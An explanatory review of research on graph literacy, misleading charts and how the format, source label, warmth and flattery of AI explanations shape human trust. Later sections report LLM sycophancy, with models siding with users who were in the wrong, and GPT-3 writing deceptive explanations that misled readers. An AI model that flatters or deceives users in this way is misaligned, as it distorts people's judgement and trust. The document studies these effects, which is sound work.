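The most widely used test of graph literacy, published by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero in 2011, has 13 questions about simple charts. They developed it with samples chosen to represent adults in the United States and Germany. According to Rice and colleagues, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggested that even basic chart reading depends on some formal education or exposure to charts. There is also a four-question version for shorter surveys.

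Rice and colleagues likewise found that people with more education read charts modestly better. After adjusting for age, income and whether people rushed, those with postgraduate education had about 31% higher odds of estimating a value correctly, and 19% higher odds of judging a statement correctly, than those who had not finished high school. Older people did somewhat worse than younger ones on both kinds of question.

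Rushing may hide part of the effect of education. The researchers counted people as rushing if they spent less than five seconds per question. 686 people rushed through the statements but only 141 through the value questions, and those with less education were more likely to rush. If they gave up because the chart was hard to read, adjusting for their speed removes some of the difference the survey was meant to measure. The scoring made this worse. People ticked the statements they thought were true, and a blank box counted as rejecting a statement, so someone who ticked nothing got both false statements right.

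The format also mattered, but no format was best for every task. People estimated values most accurately from a line chart, the only version with gridlines and percentage labels. They judged statements slightly better from stacked bars.

### When graph literacy increases a bias

People who are good at reading charts can be easier to mislead. *Biasing and debiasing health decisions with bar graphs* (Okan, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues, 2018) examines the within-the-bar bias. When a bar shows an average, the individual values lie on both sides of its tip, but people tend to think a value inside the bar is more likely than one the same distance beyond the tip, probably because they see the bar as a solid object.

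In the first experiment, 458 Spanish students imagined that they had measured their blood glucose 30 times in a week. Their glucose had started at an ideal level and then varied by up to 20% in either direction, with an average change of zero. Some students read only this text. Others also saw a chart that showed the average as the end of a bar, which either rose from the bottom of the chart or hung down from the top. All the students could then choose a treatment to raise or lower their glucose slightly, although they had no good reason to do either.

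Students who saw a rising bar leaned 0.38 standard deviations further towards raising their glucose than those who saw only text, and students who saw a hanging bar leaned 0.52 standard deviations further towards lowering it. Graph literacy made no measurable difference. But the text contained all the information, so students who found charts difficult could have avoided the bias by ignoring the chart.

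In the second experiment, with 818 American adults, those given a chart had to spend at least ten seconds on a page showing only the chart. The bias appeared again. People with higher graph literacy showed slightly more of it, but graph literacy and the presence of error bars, which mark the spread of values around an average, together explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The error bars did not reliably reduce the bias.

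The third experiment used a real chart from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, showing that women aged 20 to 39 consumed an average of 275 kilocalories of added sugar a day. The researchers showed 611 people this average as a bar, as a dot or in a table, and asked how likely it was that a woman in this group had consumed around 125 or 425 kilocalories on a given day. Both figures are 150 kilocalories from the average.

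| Display | Likelihood of 125 kcal (1 to 7) | Likelihood of 425 kcal (1 to 7) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 5.26 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Dot plot | 4.41 | 2.72 | 1.69 |
| Table | 4.25 | 3.01 | 1.24 |

Some of the gap may be justified. Nobody can eat less than zero sugar, while a few people eat far more than the average, so the lower figure could really be more common. But the gap was much larger with bars than with the same numbers in a table, which is evidence of bias. Higher graph literacy was associated with a larger gap only among people who saw the bars.

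Okan and colleagues suggest that people must read the vertical axis to know which values fall inside a bar, and that people with low graph literacy look at axes less. If so, people need some skill to make the mistake. The researchers expect true experts to avoid it but did not test any. Their more graph-literate group averaged 11.8 out of 13 on a test of fairly simple charts.

Graph literacy does protect people in other situations. Earlier studies by the same researchers found that graph-literate people paid more attention to titles, axis labels and scales, and relied less on the height of bars when it was misleading. This helps when a chart's labels contain the information needed to correct a wrong impression, but an ordinary bar chart has no label indicating that the values spread above the bar's tip as well as below it.

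People also preferred the chart that misled them. Okan and colleagues asked them how much they liked the display, how helpful it was and how much they would trust information presented that way. On a scale from 1 to 7, the bar chart averaged 4.95, compared with 4.58 for the dots and 4.56 for the table. The researchers had cited Tal and Wansink's result as one reason to expect this preference, but suggest that people may simply be more familiar with bar charts. People's trust in a chart is a poor measure of whether they have understood it.

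### Truncated axes

A familiar way to mislead people with a chart is to start its vertical axis above zero. Suppose one diagnostic system is right in 84% of cases and another in 87%. If the axis starts at zero, the second bar is 3.6% taller than the first. If it starts at 80%, the bars are 4 and 7 units high, so the second is 75% taller. Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on charts, proposed a "lie factor" that divides the size of a difference as drawn by its size in the data. Here it is 75/3.6, or about 21.

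For two bars, the lie factor is *y*/(*y* − *b*), where *y* is the value of the shorter bar and *b* is where the axis starts. Starting the axis at 50% would exaggerate the difference by a factor of only about 2.5 (84/34). The exaggeration becomes extreme when the axis starts just below the shorter bar's value. Designers are most tempted to start it there because that makes the difference easiest to see.

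*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019; journal version 2021) reports five studies of truncated bar charts. Participants judged differences to be larger on truncated charts than on untruncated ones, and 83.5% of them showed this effect. It persisted after the researchers taught participants about truncation, and graph literacy did not predict its size. PhD students in both quantitative fields and the humanities were also susceptible. Those in quantitative fields were slightly less so, but only when they had not been warned about truncated axes.

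The 83.5% figure does not measure how badly each person was misled. If everyone who rates truncated charts even slightly higher on average counts as affected, random variation alone would put about half of people in that category. The effect also persisted after teaching, which is more troubling because it suggests that people can know about the trick and still fall for it.

One possible reason is that people form an impression of a chart before they read it closely. *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* (Wijnker, Burger and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases of chart reading. People first glance at the heights and slopes and reach a preliminary conclusion, then read the labels and numbers if they are interested enough. The first impression tends to survive the second phase. *The Pictorial–Semantic–Task Framework for Understanding Graph Comprehension* (2026) gives the example of a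 steeply rising line, which people may take for rapid improvement even though the axis is labelled "Errors". Knowing the rules for reading charts helps only in the second phase, which may be too late to correct the first impression.

But an exaggerated impression does not necessarily change what people think about the subject. In *Misleading graphs in context*, Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022) showed people a line chart of a rising trend, either normal or truncated to make the rise look steeper, in one of two contexts. Truncation had no significant effect on their opinion of the trend or their estimate of the increase. Only the context affected their opinions, and graph literacy made no difference.

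This conflicts with Yang and colleagues less directly than it seems to. A bar shows a quantity by its length, which truncation distorts, while a line shows it by position. Driessen and colleagues also asked about opinions and estimates, whereas the bar-chart studies asked how large a difference looked. Together, the results give good reason to think that truncated bars make differences look bigger, but much less reason to think that they change people's minds. For example, *How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions* describes a concern among researchers that truncated bars make opposing political groups seem further apart than they are, but a voter could overestimate that gap without changing their own views.

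Starting the axis at zero can also mislead. A chart of a patient's temperature that began at 0°C would make a dangerous fever look almost flat. Correll, Bertini and Franconeri argue in *Truncating the Y-Axis* that truncation can help or harm depending on the chart's purpose. The two diagnostic systems have error rates of 16% and 13%, so a chart of their errors that starts at zero would show one bar 23% taller than the other. A chart of their accuracy that also starts at zero would show one bar 3.6% taller. Both charts are correct, and which is more useful depends on whether the person choosing a system cares more about the cases it gets right or the ones it gets wrong.

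### Correcting a misleading chart

Showing people a correct chart seems to work better than telling them to be careful. In an earlier experiment with a general audience, Wijnker and colleagues found that the most effective correction they tried was showing the correct chart alongside the misleading one. Their 2026 study tested corrections on young people in vocational education, whom chart-reading researchers have rarely studied.

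In that study, 130 Dutch participants aged 16 to 25 judged the size of differences on charts about topics like phone fees and Netflix series. Some charts were accurate, while others had truncated bars, pictures that grew in width as well as height, or three-dimensional pies, which make the front slices look bigger. Participants then judged corrected versions of the misleading charts, followed by a new set of accurate and misleading ones.

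The corrections reduced the misleading effect, and participants were also less misled by new charts of the same types. But every participant saw corrections, so some of this improvement could have come from practice. A comparison group that judged as many charts without corrections would have shown how much came from practice.

Half of the corrections kept the original's colourful style, and half removed the colours and decoration. Wijnker and colleagues found no difference between the two styles, although designers often recommend the plainer one because it keeps attention on the data. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but either style could still have a smaller advantage.

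## How the format of an AI explanation changes its effect

An AI explanation can be a chart, a confidence figure, a list of the factors behind a decision, a set of similar cases or a paragraph written by an LLM. These formats rarely contain the same information, so an experiment that compares two of them usually compares content as well as presentation.

### One decision in six formats

Suppose an AI examines a chest X-ray and the patient's notes and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. It could explain this conclusion in at least six ways.

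| Format | What the doctor sees | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure | "Pneumonia, 82%" | Whether the AI is right in about 82% of the cases where it gives this figure, if she has its record |
| Feature list | Shadow in right lung +40, fever +25, age −5 | Whether the patient really has these features, and whether they matter medically |
| Heat map | The X-ray with the lower right lung coloured red | Whether the AI responded to the lung or to something irrelevant, such as a label on the film |
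| Similar cases | Three earlier X-rays of patients with pneumonia | Whether they really resemble this one |
| Counterfactual | "Without the fever, the AI would not have diagnosed pneumonia" | Whether that change should alter the diagnosis |
| Prose | "The fever and the shadow together suggest an infection" | Whether each statement is true and the conclusion follows |

Each format also leaves something out. The heat map shows where the AI found its evidence but not what it found there. The similar cases don't include X-rays that look much the same but come from patients with a different illness. The paragraph can be correct about the patient without accurately describing how the AI reached its answer.

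Even the checks in the table can be unreliable. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that small changes to a case can greatly shift an AI's confidence figure. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) cite research in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions* in which heat maps helped people learn which parts of an image a system was sensitive to, but did not help them predict its answers for new images.

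### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of explanation formats among professionals. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation; a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of five possible conditions with a comment on each; or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

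Radiologists were most accurate when they saw step-by-step reasoning. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists without AI, 7.2 points higher than that of those who saw the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than that of those who saw the list. The 7.2-point advantage is the least certain of these, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2.

The researchers also recorded how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, which they took as a sign of following it. The table shows ranges because the rate of agreement depended on whether the explanation was correct. The figures for the list refer to its first entry.

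| Format | GPT-4 right | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 63 words |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 209 words |
| Step-by-step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 189 words |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time, no less often than with the plain diagnosis. They did make better use of correct advice.

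The plain diagnosis also included some explanation. In the published example, it contained three short paragraphs that linked the scans to the conclusion. The comparison may therefore be closer to one between a short explanation and a long one than between an explanation and none.

Some of the 7.2-point advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. One more case with right advice would add between 1 and 4.5 points to the radiologists' average score, depending on how many of them would have found the answer despite wrong advice. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for GPT-4's accuracy, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning still did better than those who saw either of the other formats. But when they looked only at cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally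 wrong, they found no significant advantage. The list group scored 96% on those cases and the step-by-step group 94%. The researchers note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

### Why a familiar list led doctors astray

Radiologists who saw an AI's advice as a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions, followed wrong advice at least twice as often as those who saw the other formats. This may be surprising, because doctors draw up such lists themselves to avoid settling too early on their first idea.

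Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list narrowed the range of diagnoses the radiologists considered. A list of five can seem complete, whereas the other two formats proposed one diagnosis and left doctors to think of alternatives if something did not fit. They cite earlier work on fault trees, diagrams that break a problem down into its possible causes, as evidence that people are less likely to notice an omission when a diagram has more branches.

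One of their cases shows how this could happen. A 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for several years had a mass in that eye socket and growths in her liver. She had melanoma of the eye. The plain and step-by-step outputs both raised melanoma, but the list left it out. The list put metastatic carcinoma first as the "best fit" and explained why each of the other four conditions was less likely. A doctor who worked through the list by elimination, a respectable method, would have reached the wrong diagnosis.

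However, incomplete lists cannot fully explain why radiologists followed wrong advice. GPT-4's first entry was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the correct diagnosis was second. Radiologists who followed the AI in those three cases could see the correct diagnosis, so the ranking or the comments probably misled them. The format's familiarity may also have contributed. Writing a differential diagnosis requires a doctor to think of alternatives, so a doctor who receives one may feel that somebody has already done this. The experiment did not test these possibilities. Testing an unranked list, or one that ended with "none of these", would help to separate them.

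The size of the effect is also uncertain. The first entry in the list was wrong in seven cases, while the step-by-step answer was wrong in only four, so the two groups did not face the same mistakes. The radiologists also did not record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so some who seemed to follow a tempting wrong answer might have reached it without the AI.

### Similar cases, rules and highlights

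Cau and colleagues compared formats by the kind of reasoning they require. Inductive explanations showed similar examples, and people had to work out what the examples had in common. Deductive explanations stated which features the AI had found and how they led to its answer. Abductive explanations highlighted the parts of the image or text that had influenced the AI, and people had to judge why those parts mattered. In one experiment, 659 people identified handwritten digits, and in another, 665 people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. A quarter of the conditions in each experiment had no explanation.

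The inductive style, which showed people similar examples, was the most persuasive overall, including when the AI was wrong. It most clearly reduced accuracy on digits where the AI was confident but wrong, cutting the odds of a correct answer to about an eighth of what they were without an explanation. A person with a 50% chance of getting the digit right without an explanation would have had about an 11% chance after seeing similar examples. The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running it many times with random parts switched off and checking how much its answers varied.

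One likely reason is that an AI picks similar examples that match its own answer. If it mistakes a badly written 4 for a 9, it can show several 9s that look like the 4. The reader sees a real resemblance but doesn't see the 4s that would have looked just as similar. Cau and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which examples made an AI's wrong answers seem less wrong to people.

With both digits and reviews, highlights made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was high and more often when its confidence was low, which is roughly the opposite of what a designer would want. People recognized only about 22% of the cases in which the AI was uncertain, so showing them an answer with an explanation did little to reveal that uncertainty.

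With reviews, no explanation style changed how the AI's confidence affected people's accuracy. People in both experiments said they relied mainly on the digit or review itself. It may be easier to form an independent view of a review than of an ambiguous digit.

### Feature lists and counterfactuals

People often ask why one thing happened instead of another, so a counterfactual seems like a natural way to explain a decision. *AI Trust* (de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues, 2023) compared counterfactuals with a feature list in an online game about deciding which mushrooms were safe to eat. The researchers recruited 215 people and analysed the results of 211. Each person played one round with an AI that was 96% accurate in testing and another with an AI that was 60% accurate, and learned after every mushroom whether they had chosen well.

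| Explanation | Trust score (0 to 7) | Followed the good AI | Followed the poor AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 84% | 84% |
| Counterfactual | 4.60 | 84% | 81% |
| Feature list | 4.98 | 93% | 75% |

The counterfactuals made no reliable difference. The feature list raised people's ratings of the AI's reliability and competence about as much for the poor AI as for the good one. De Brito Duarte and colleagues therefore warn that explanations can lead people to rely too much on an unreliable system.

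The questionnaire answers suggest unwarranted trust, but people's behaviour does not fit that warning. Those who saw the feature list followed the poor AI less often and the good AI more often than those who saw no explanation, which suggests that they became better at telling a good AI from a bad one. The feature list also did well on the test of warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, because reliance changed by 18 points between the two AIs with the list and not at all without an explanation.

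The published figures don't separate right advice from wrong advice within each round, so they can't show whether people rejected the AI's advice on the mushrooms it got wrong. Following a poor AI less often doesn't always improve decisions. If people had rejected the 60% accurate AI's advice at random, following it 75% of the time instead of 84% would have led to about two fewer correct decisions per hundred. The drop would have helped only if most of the extra advice they rejected was wrong.

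De Brito Duarte and colleagues think the feature list worked because it also gave people a sense of how uncertain the AI was. If so, a confidence figure might have had the same effect. They cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence information helped people match their trust to the AI's accuracy, while explanations of individual features did not.

### Stories, length and confident wording

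Feature lists and counterfactuals often come as tables of numbers, which an LLM can turn into a readable story. According to Marusich and colleagues, general users in a study by Martens and colleagues found the stories more convincing than the original explanations in 93% of cases for feature lists and 90% for counterfactuals. These figures don't measure how well people made decisions. Agreement with the AI did not rise, and the summary by Marusich and colleagues does not report agreement separately for the AI's right and wrong decisions.

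In their own experiment, Marusich and colleagues found that LLM explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. About 30% of people did better than the AI when they saw only its prediction, and 31% did with a neutral explanation, compared with 23% to 24% with a persuasive one. The difference could be due to chance. People also took longer to decide after reading the most extreme explanations.

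Length may be one reason stories and other prose convince people. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that readers who cannot judge the reasons they are given may be impressed by how many there are. Marusich and colleagues cite research showing that LLMs write texts of quite different lengths when asked for different persuasive styles, and that limiting the length can make the texts less persuasive. Their own explanations were of similar length in all three styles, so length probably did not cause the differences between them.

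The radiology experiment provides mixed evidence on the effect of length. The list and the step-by-step reasoning were both about three times as long as the plain diagnosis, but only the list made radiologists follow wrong advice more often. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for length and the time radiologists spent, the step-by-step advantage over the plain diagnosis shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5. This adjustment is hard to interpret because a chain of reasoning has to be longer than a bare conclusion. A better test would pad the plain diagnosis with true but useless sentences to match the others' length.

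Confident wording raises a similar problem, because an LLM can sound sure of an answer that it has little basis for. Marusich and colleagues report that Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in an LLM's answers with the model's confidence, and found that people given explanations tended to overestimate the model's accuracy. Cau and colleagues describe an experiment on predicting incomes in which people switched to the AI's answer more often when they could see its confidence score. Showing the score helps only if the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

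### How closely people read explanations

People may not read an AI's explanation, though most of these accounts assume they do. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) assumed this too until they saw the data for *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They had asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the step that showed the AI's suggestion.

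The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the obviously wrong answer inside one of the explanations. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. This figure overstates how careless people were, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and the researchers later decided that they had hidden it too well. People generally spent about half as long on the second step when the AI agreed with them.

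Final answers given within two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds. This suggests that many people could do the task well from a glance at the student's record and the AI's answer. It doesn't show that reading explanations is harmful, because people probably spent longer on harder cases.

The experiment also varied how people saw the facts that had influenced the AI. Some saw them highlighted in the student's record, some saw a bar chart, some read a text, and a fourth group saw no explanation. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, text multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 6.5 compared with no explanation (confidence interval 2 to 22), and a bar chart by about 4.9 (1.2 to 21). Both estimates are very imprecise. Highlighting had no reliable effect, and the effect of text was much smaller among people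 with experience of AI.

Across all formats, people switched to the AI's advice 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Text explanations made people without AI experience more willing to switch but hardly more selective. They switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. People with AI experience who read the same texts switched 51% and 37% of the time. With bar charts, the experienced group switched more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%).

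Spillner and colleagues looked for these patterns after collecting the data and did not test most of the differences between small groups. The formats were also studied in separate rounds. People saw highlighting or no explanation in the first round, for which the researchers chose the AI's suggestions by hand and devised explanations to fit. The text and the bar chart came from a second round that used a real model. Some of the difference between highlighting and text could therefore come from the content of the explanations rather than their format.

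Marusich and colleagues discouraged skimming by revealing their explanations word by word and holding back the answer buttons until the end. However, this makes the experiment less like ordinary use, where people can click without waiting for the full explanation.

### Why the results conflict

The effect of explaining an AI's answer with examples can depend on the task. In Cau and colleagues' work, similar examples led people to accept a confident AI's mistakes about digits. But the same paper describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people judging the nutrients in food corrected a wrong AI more often with examples than with rules. It may be easier for people to see that an example doesn't match a meal than that it doesn't match a smudged digit, because they know what food looks like.

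The effect of an explanation's format also depends on the task people are given. Buçinca and colleagues had some people predict what the AI would say and others make the decision themselves. People trusted the AI more with examples when they were predicting its answers, and more with rules when they were making the decision. Researchers who only test whether people can predict an AI's answers could therefore recommend the wrong format for people who have to act on those answers.

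Findings about counterfactuals depend heavily on how researchers make and judge the explanations. Silva and colleagues gave 286 people advice on everyday reasoning questions, with one of seven kinds of explanation or none. People rated counterfactuals as significantly more understandable and useful than no explanation, which seems to contradict the results of the mushroom game. However, Silva and colleagues wrote their counterfactuals by hand as ordinary sentences and improved them through pilot studies, whereas de Brito Duarte and colleagues generated those in the mushroom game with software. They also suggest that their players knew too little about mushrooms to use counterfactuals, and mention earlier research in which experts felt more competent with them.

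People's ratings of explanations can also fail to match their behaviour within a single experiment, as happened in the mushroom experiment. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, but followed wrong advice far more often with the list. In Silva and colleagues' experiment, people who rated the explanations highly also tended to trust the AI more, but they were no more likely to accept its advice, whether right or wrong. People rated a table of probabilities lowest of all, and gave better ratings to a sentence that presented similar percentages as the share of experts who had chosen each answer.

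Silva and colleagues found no significant difference between formats in trust, accuracy, or acceptance of right or wrong advice. But the experiment had only about 36 people per format, so it didn't have a good chance of detecting differences smaller than around two-thirds of a standard deviation.

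## Who gives the explanation and in what tone

People may accept an explanation more readily from a hospital than from an unknown app, or from a friendly chatbot than from a curt one. An AI may also persuade people by taking their side or by showing that others agree with it. These cues could all raise trust without changing the reasons given. Jacovi and colleagues proposed a causal test under which such trust is warranted only if the social signal would have been different if the system were worse.

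### Human and AI labels

A source's standing is often good evidence that its advice is sound, as when a patient who can't judge medical advice relies on a doctor's standing. Knowing only that the source is a human or an AI is much weaker evidence, since both groups include good and bad advisers.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested these labels in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing* (2022). They asked 128 people to judge 14 true and false news headlines before and after reading an explanation written by GPT-3, an early LLM. Honest explanations argued for the right verdict and deceptive ones for the wrong one. The researchers attributed the explanations to either a human fact-checker or an AI fact-checking system. The table shows people's average accuracy, weighted by how sure they were.

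| Headline | Before the explanation | After an honest one | After a deceptive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 53% | 84% | 42% |
| False | 63% | 79% | 26% |

Honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 points on average, and deceptive ones lowered it by about as much. Labeling the source as human or AI seemed to make no difference. Accuracy was 56% with the human label and 58% with the AI label, and average trust ratings were 3.74 and 3.72, respectively.

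The trust ratings are better evidence than the accuracy figures that the label had little effect. Danry and colleagues, who presented the work as an extended abstract, give each label's accuracy only for honest and deceptive explanations combined. If people had followed the human fact-checker more closely, they would have done better with honest explanations and worse with deceptive ones, and the two changes would have roughly cancelled out. The combined accuracy therefore can't show whether the label changed how persuasive the explanations were, a problem the trust ratings don't have.

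A larger experiment measured persuasion directly. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labeled the message as written by an expert AI model or by a human policy expert, or gave it no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The AI label and no label had almost the same effect. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

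Earlier studies often found that people rated AI sources less favorably. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes a study in which people liked vaccine messages less when the label named an AI instead of an authority like the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In another, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI, especially compared with a human expert. But many of these studies asked people to rate a message or its source instead of measuring whether the message changed their minds. In one experiment from the survey, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use it.

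Both labels that Gallegos and colleagues used described the source as an expert. Their result therefore suggests that a human expert has little advantage over an "expert" AI, but it doesn't show that claims of expertise have no effect. They also chose policies on which few people held firm views.

### Organizations that back an AI

An organization's name can be evidence that an AI is reliable if the organization tests the system and would withdraw it for performing badly. Legal responsibility gives the organization a reason to do both. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal also rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

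In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on how people use AI advice that may contain plausible errors. They suggest that a branded interface may make it harder for people to judge how far to trust a system, but call this question understudied. None of the 18 studies in their main table appears to have varied an organization's name or logo. Most of the evidence comes from related situations, such as people searching for products with an LLM.

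They also point out that a company may warn users about errors while its marketing presents the system as reliable or already vetted. This encourages users to assume that someone has checked the answers. In one case they cite, DoNotPay received a $193,000 penalty for marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer. Customers can't tell from a name on the screen whether the organization has tested the system or only bought it.

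### Warmth and human-likeness

Warmth might persuade people because they take it as a sign of good intentions, or because questioning a friendly adviser feels rude. Kindness is at least some evidence of goodwill in a person, but a chatbot's warmth may come from a single line of instructions, which a developer can add to a bad model as easily as to a good one.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six hard factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Some people saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional language, opening with "Amazing question!" and ending with an offer to help further. Everyone could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

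When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled people's odds of choosing its answer. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have had about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one. The researchers emphasize this result because it was statistically significant. But warmth raised the odds of agreeing with right answers by almost as much, and that result only just missed significance. Warmth, like explanation A in the invented example, seems to have made people more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong.

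People agreed more often with the chatbot's wrong answers when it used the warm style, but the style had no measurable effect on their accuracy or on whether they checked the answers. Both results are possible because every question had two other wrong options, and a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick one of those.

The experiment may understate the effect of warmth. People found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.8 out of 7 compared with 5.7 for the warm one. The analysis also adjusted for how much people trusted chatbots in general, which the researchers asked about only after the task. If the warm chatbot had raised that trust, the adjustment would have hidden part of its effect.

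Whether participants checked other sources depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

Two other findings on tone conflict, but they could both be right because one concerns extroversion and the other politeness. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse. Blanchard and colleagues cite one by Pak and colleagues in which a polite AI made people less susceptible to its errors during a difficult quiz.

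### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 LLMs endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

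An adviser's agreement is evidence that a user is right if the adviser would have objected to a mistake. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that she was in the wrong, and an AI sides with 90% of users who are in the right (an invented figure). If it also sides with 51% of those in the wrong, its support should raise her confidence that she was right to only 0.90/(0.90 + 0.51), or 64%. If it sided with only 10% of those in the wrong, its support should raise her confidence to 90%. The more flattering AI's criticism would be stronger evidence than its support. It criticizes 49% of users in the wrong and 10% of those in the right, so its criticism should make her 83% sure that she was in the wrong.

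Cheng and colleagues then tested how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. People whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the AI more, rating its capability and reliability 8% higher and its morality and integrity 9% higher, and said they were more likely to use it again.

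People did not seem to notice the flattery. They described the AI as objective or fair about equally often whether it supported or criticized them. This may be because people who believe they were right have some reason to think an adviser who agrees with them has good judgement. But the AI's agreement isn't evidence of good judgement if it would have agreed with them whether or not they were right.

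The experiment had no neutral AI for comparison, so the difference in trust could mean that people trusted the flattering AI more than usual or the critical one less. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared five levels of validation, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". People recognized the increasing flattery, but their trust and their ratings of the AI's competence did not change linearly with it. The paper suggests that moderate validation may have raised both, because the AI seemed socially appropriate but still capable of analysis. If so, a mildly flattering system could be harder to guard against than an extremely flattering one.

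A friendly tone doesn't necessarily add to the effect of flattery. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a verdict from an AI that either agreed with them or criticized them. The verdict was written in the style of a close friend or a machine. The style didn't change how right people felt. A friendly style made the critical AI seem more moral by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7, but the published estimates suggest that it didn't do so for the AI that agreed with them. This difference between the two AIs was only modestly significant and needs to be replicated.

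### Agreement from other people

Agreement among people is strong evidence if they reached their views independently and can recognize a right answer. Suppose three doctors are each right 80% of the time when choosing between two equally likely diagnoses. If they examine a patient separately and all agree, the chance that they are right is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 80%. A patient who hears three matching opinions may not know whether the doctors reached them independently.

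Ratings from other users can be unreliable because users may see earlier ratings before giving their own, and often cannot tell whether an answer is right. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants rated the flattering AI's responses 9% higher in quality than the critical AI's. An app that displayed such ratings would steer new users towards the flattering AI. In Okan and colleagues' experiments on bar charts, people likewise preferred the format that misled them most. Because approval ratings show what users like, they are much more useful for choosing a pleasant interface than for choosing a reliable adviser.

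A second AI can also seem to provide independent support. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who visited more AI pages were more accurate when the original chatbot was right, but not measurably so when it was wrong. Participants chose whether to consult another AI, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. But a second AI could plausibly miss the first one's mistakes, because the researchers deliberately wrote questions that confuse chatbots. Online sources conflict on the answers, so another AI could easily repeat the same error.

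These two experiments are relevant to whether agreement is good evidence. They don't measure how strongly agreement persuades people, because participants weren't told what other users had thought of the answers.

### Personal appeals compared with facts

If LLMs persuade people mainly through social skill, tailoring a message to its reader should matter more than filling it with facts. The largest tests of this are experiments on political persuasion. They show what makes an AI's text persuasive, but only indirectly what might make people trust the AI. A voter may come to support a policy because a chatbot gave her good arguments for it, without becoming more willing to depend on the chatbot.

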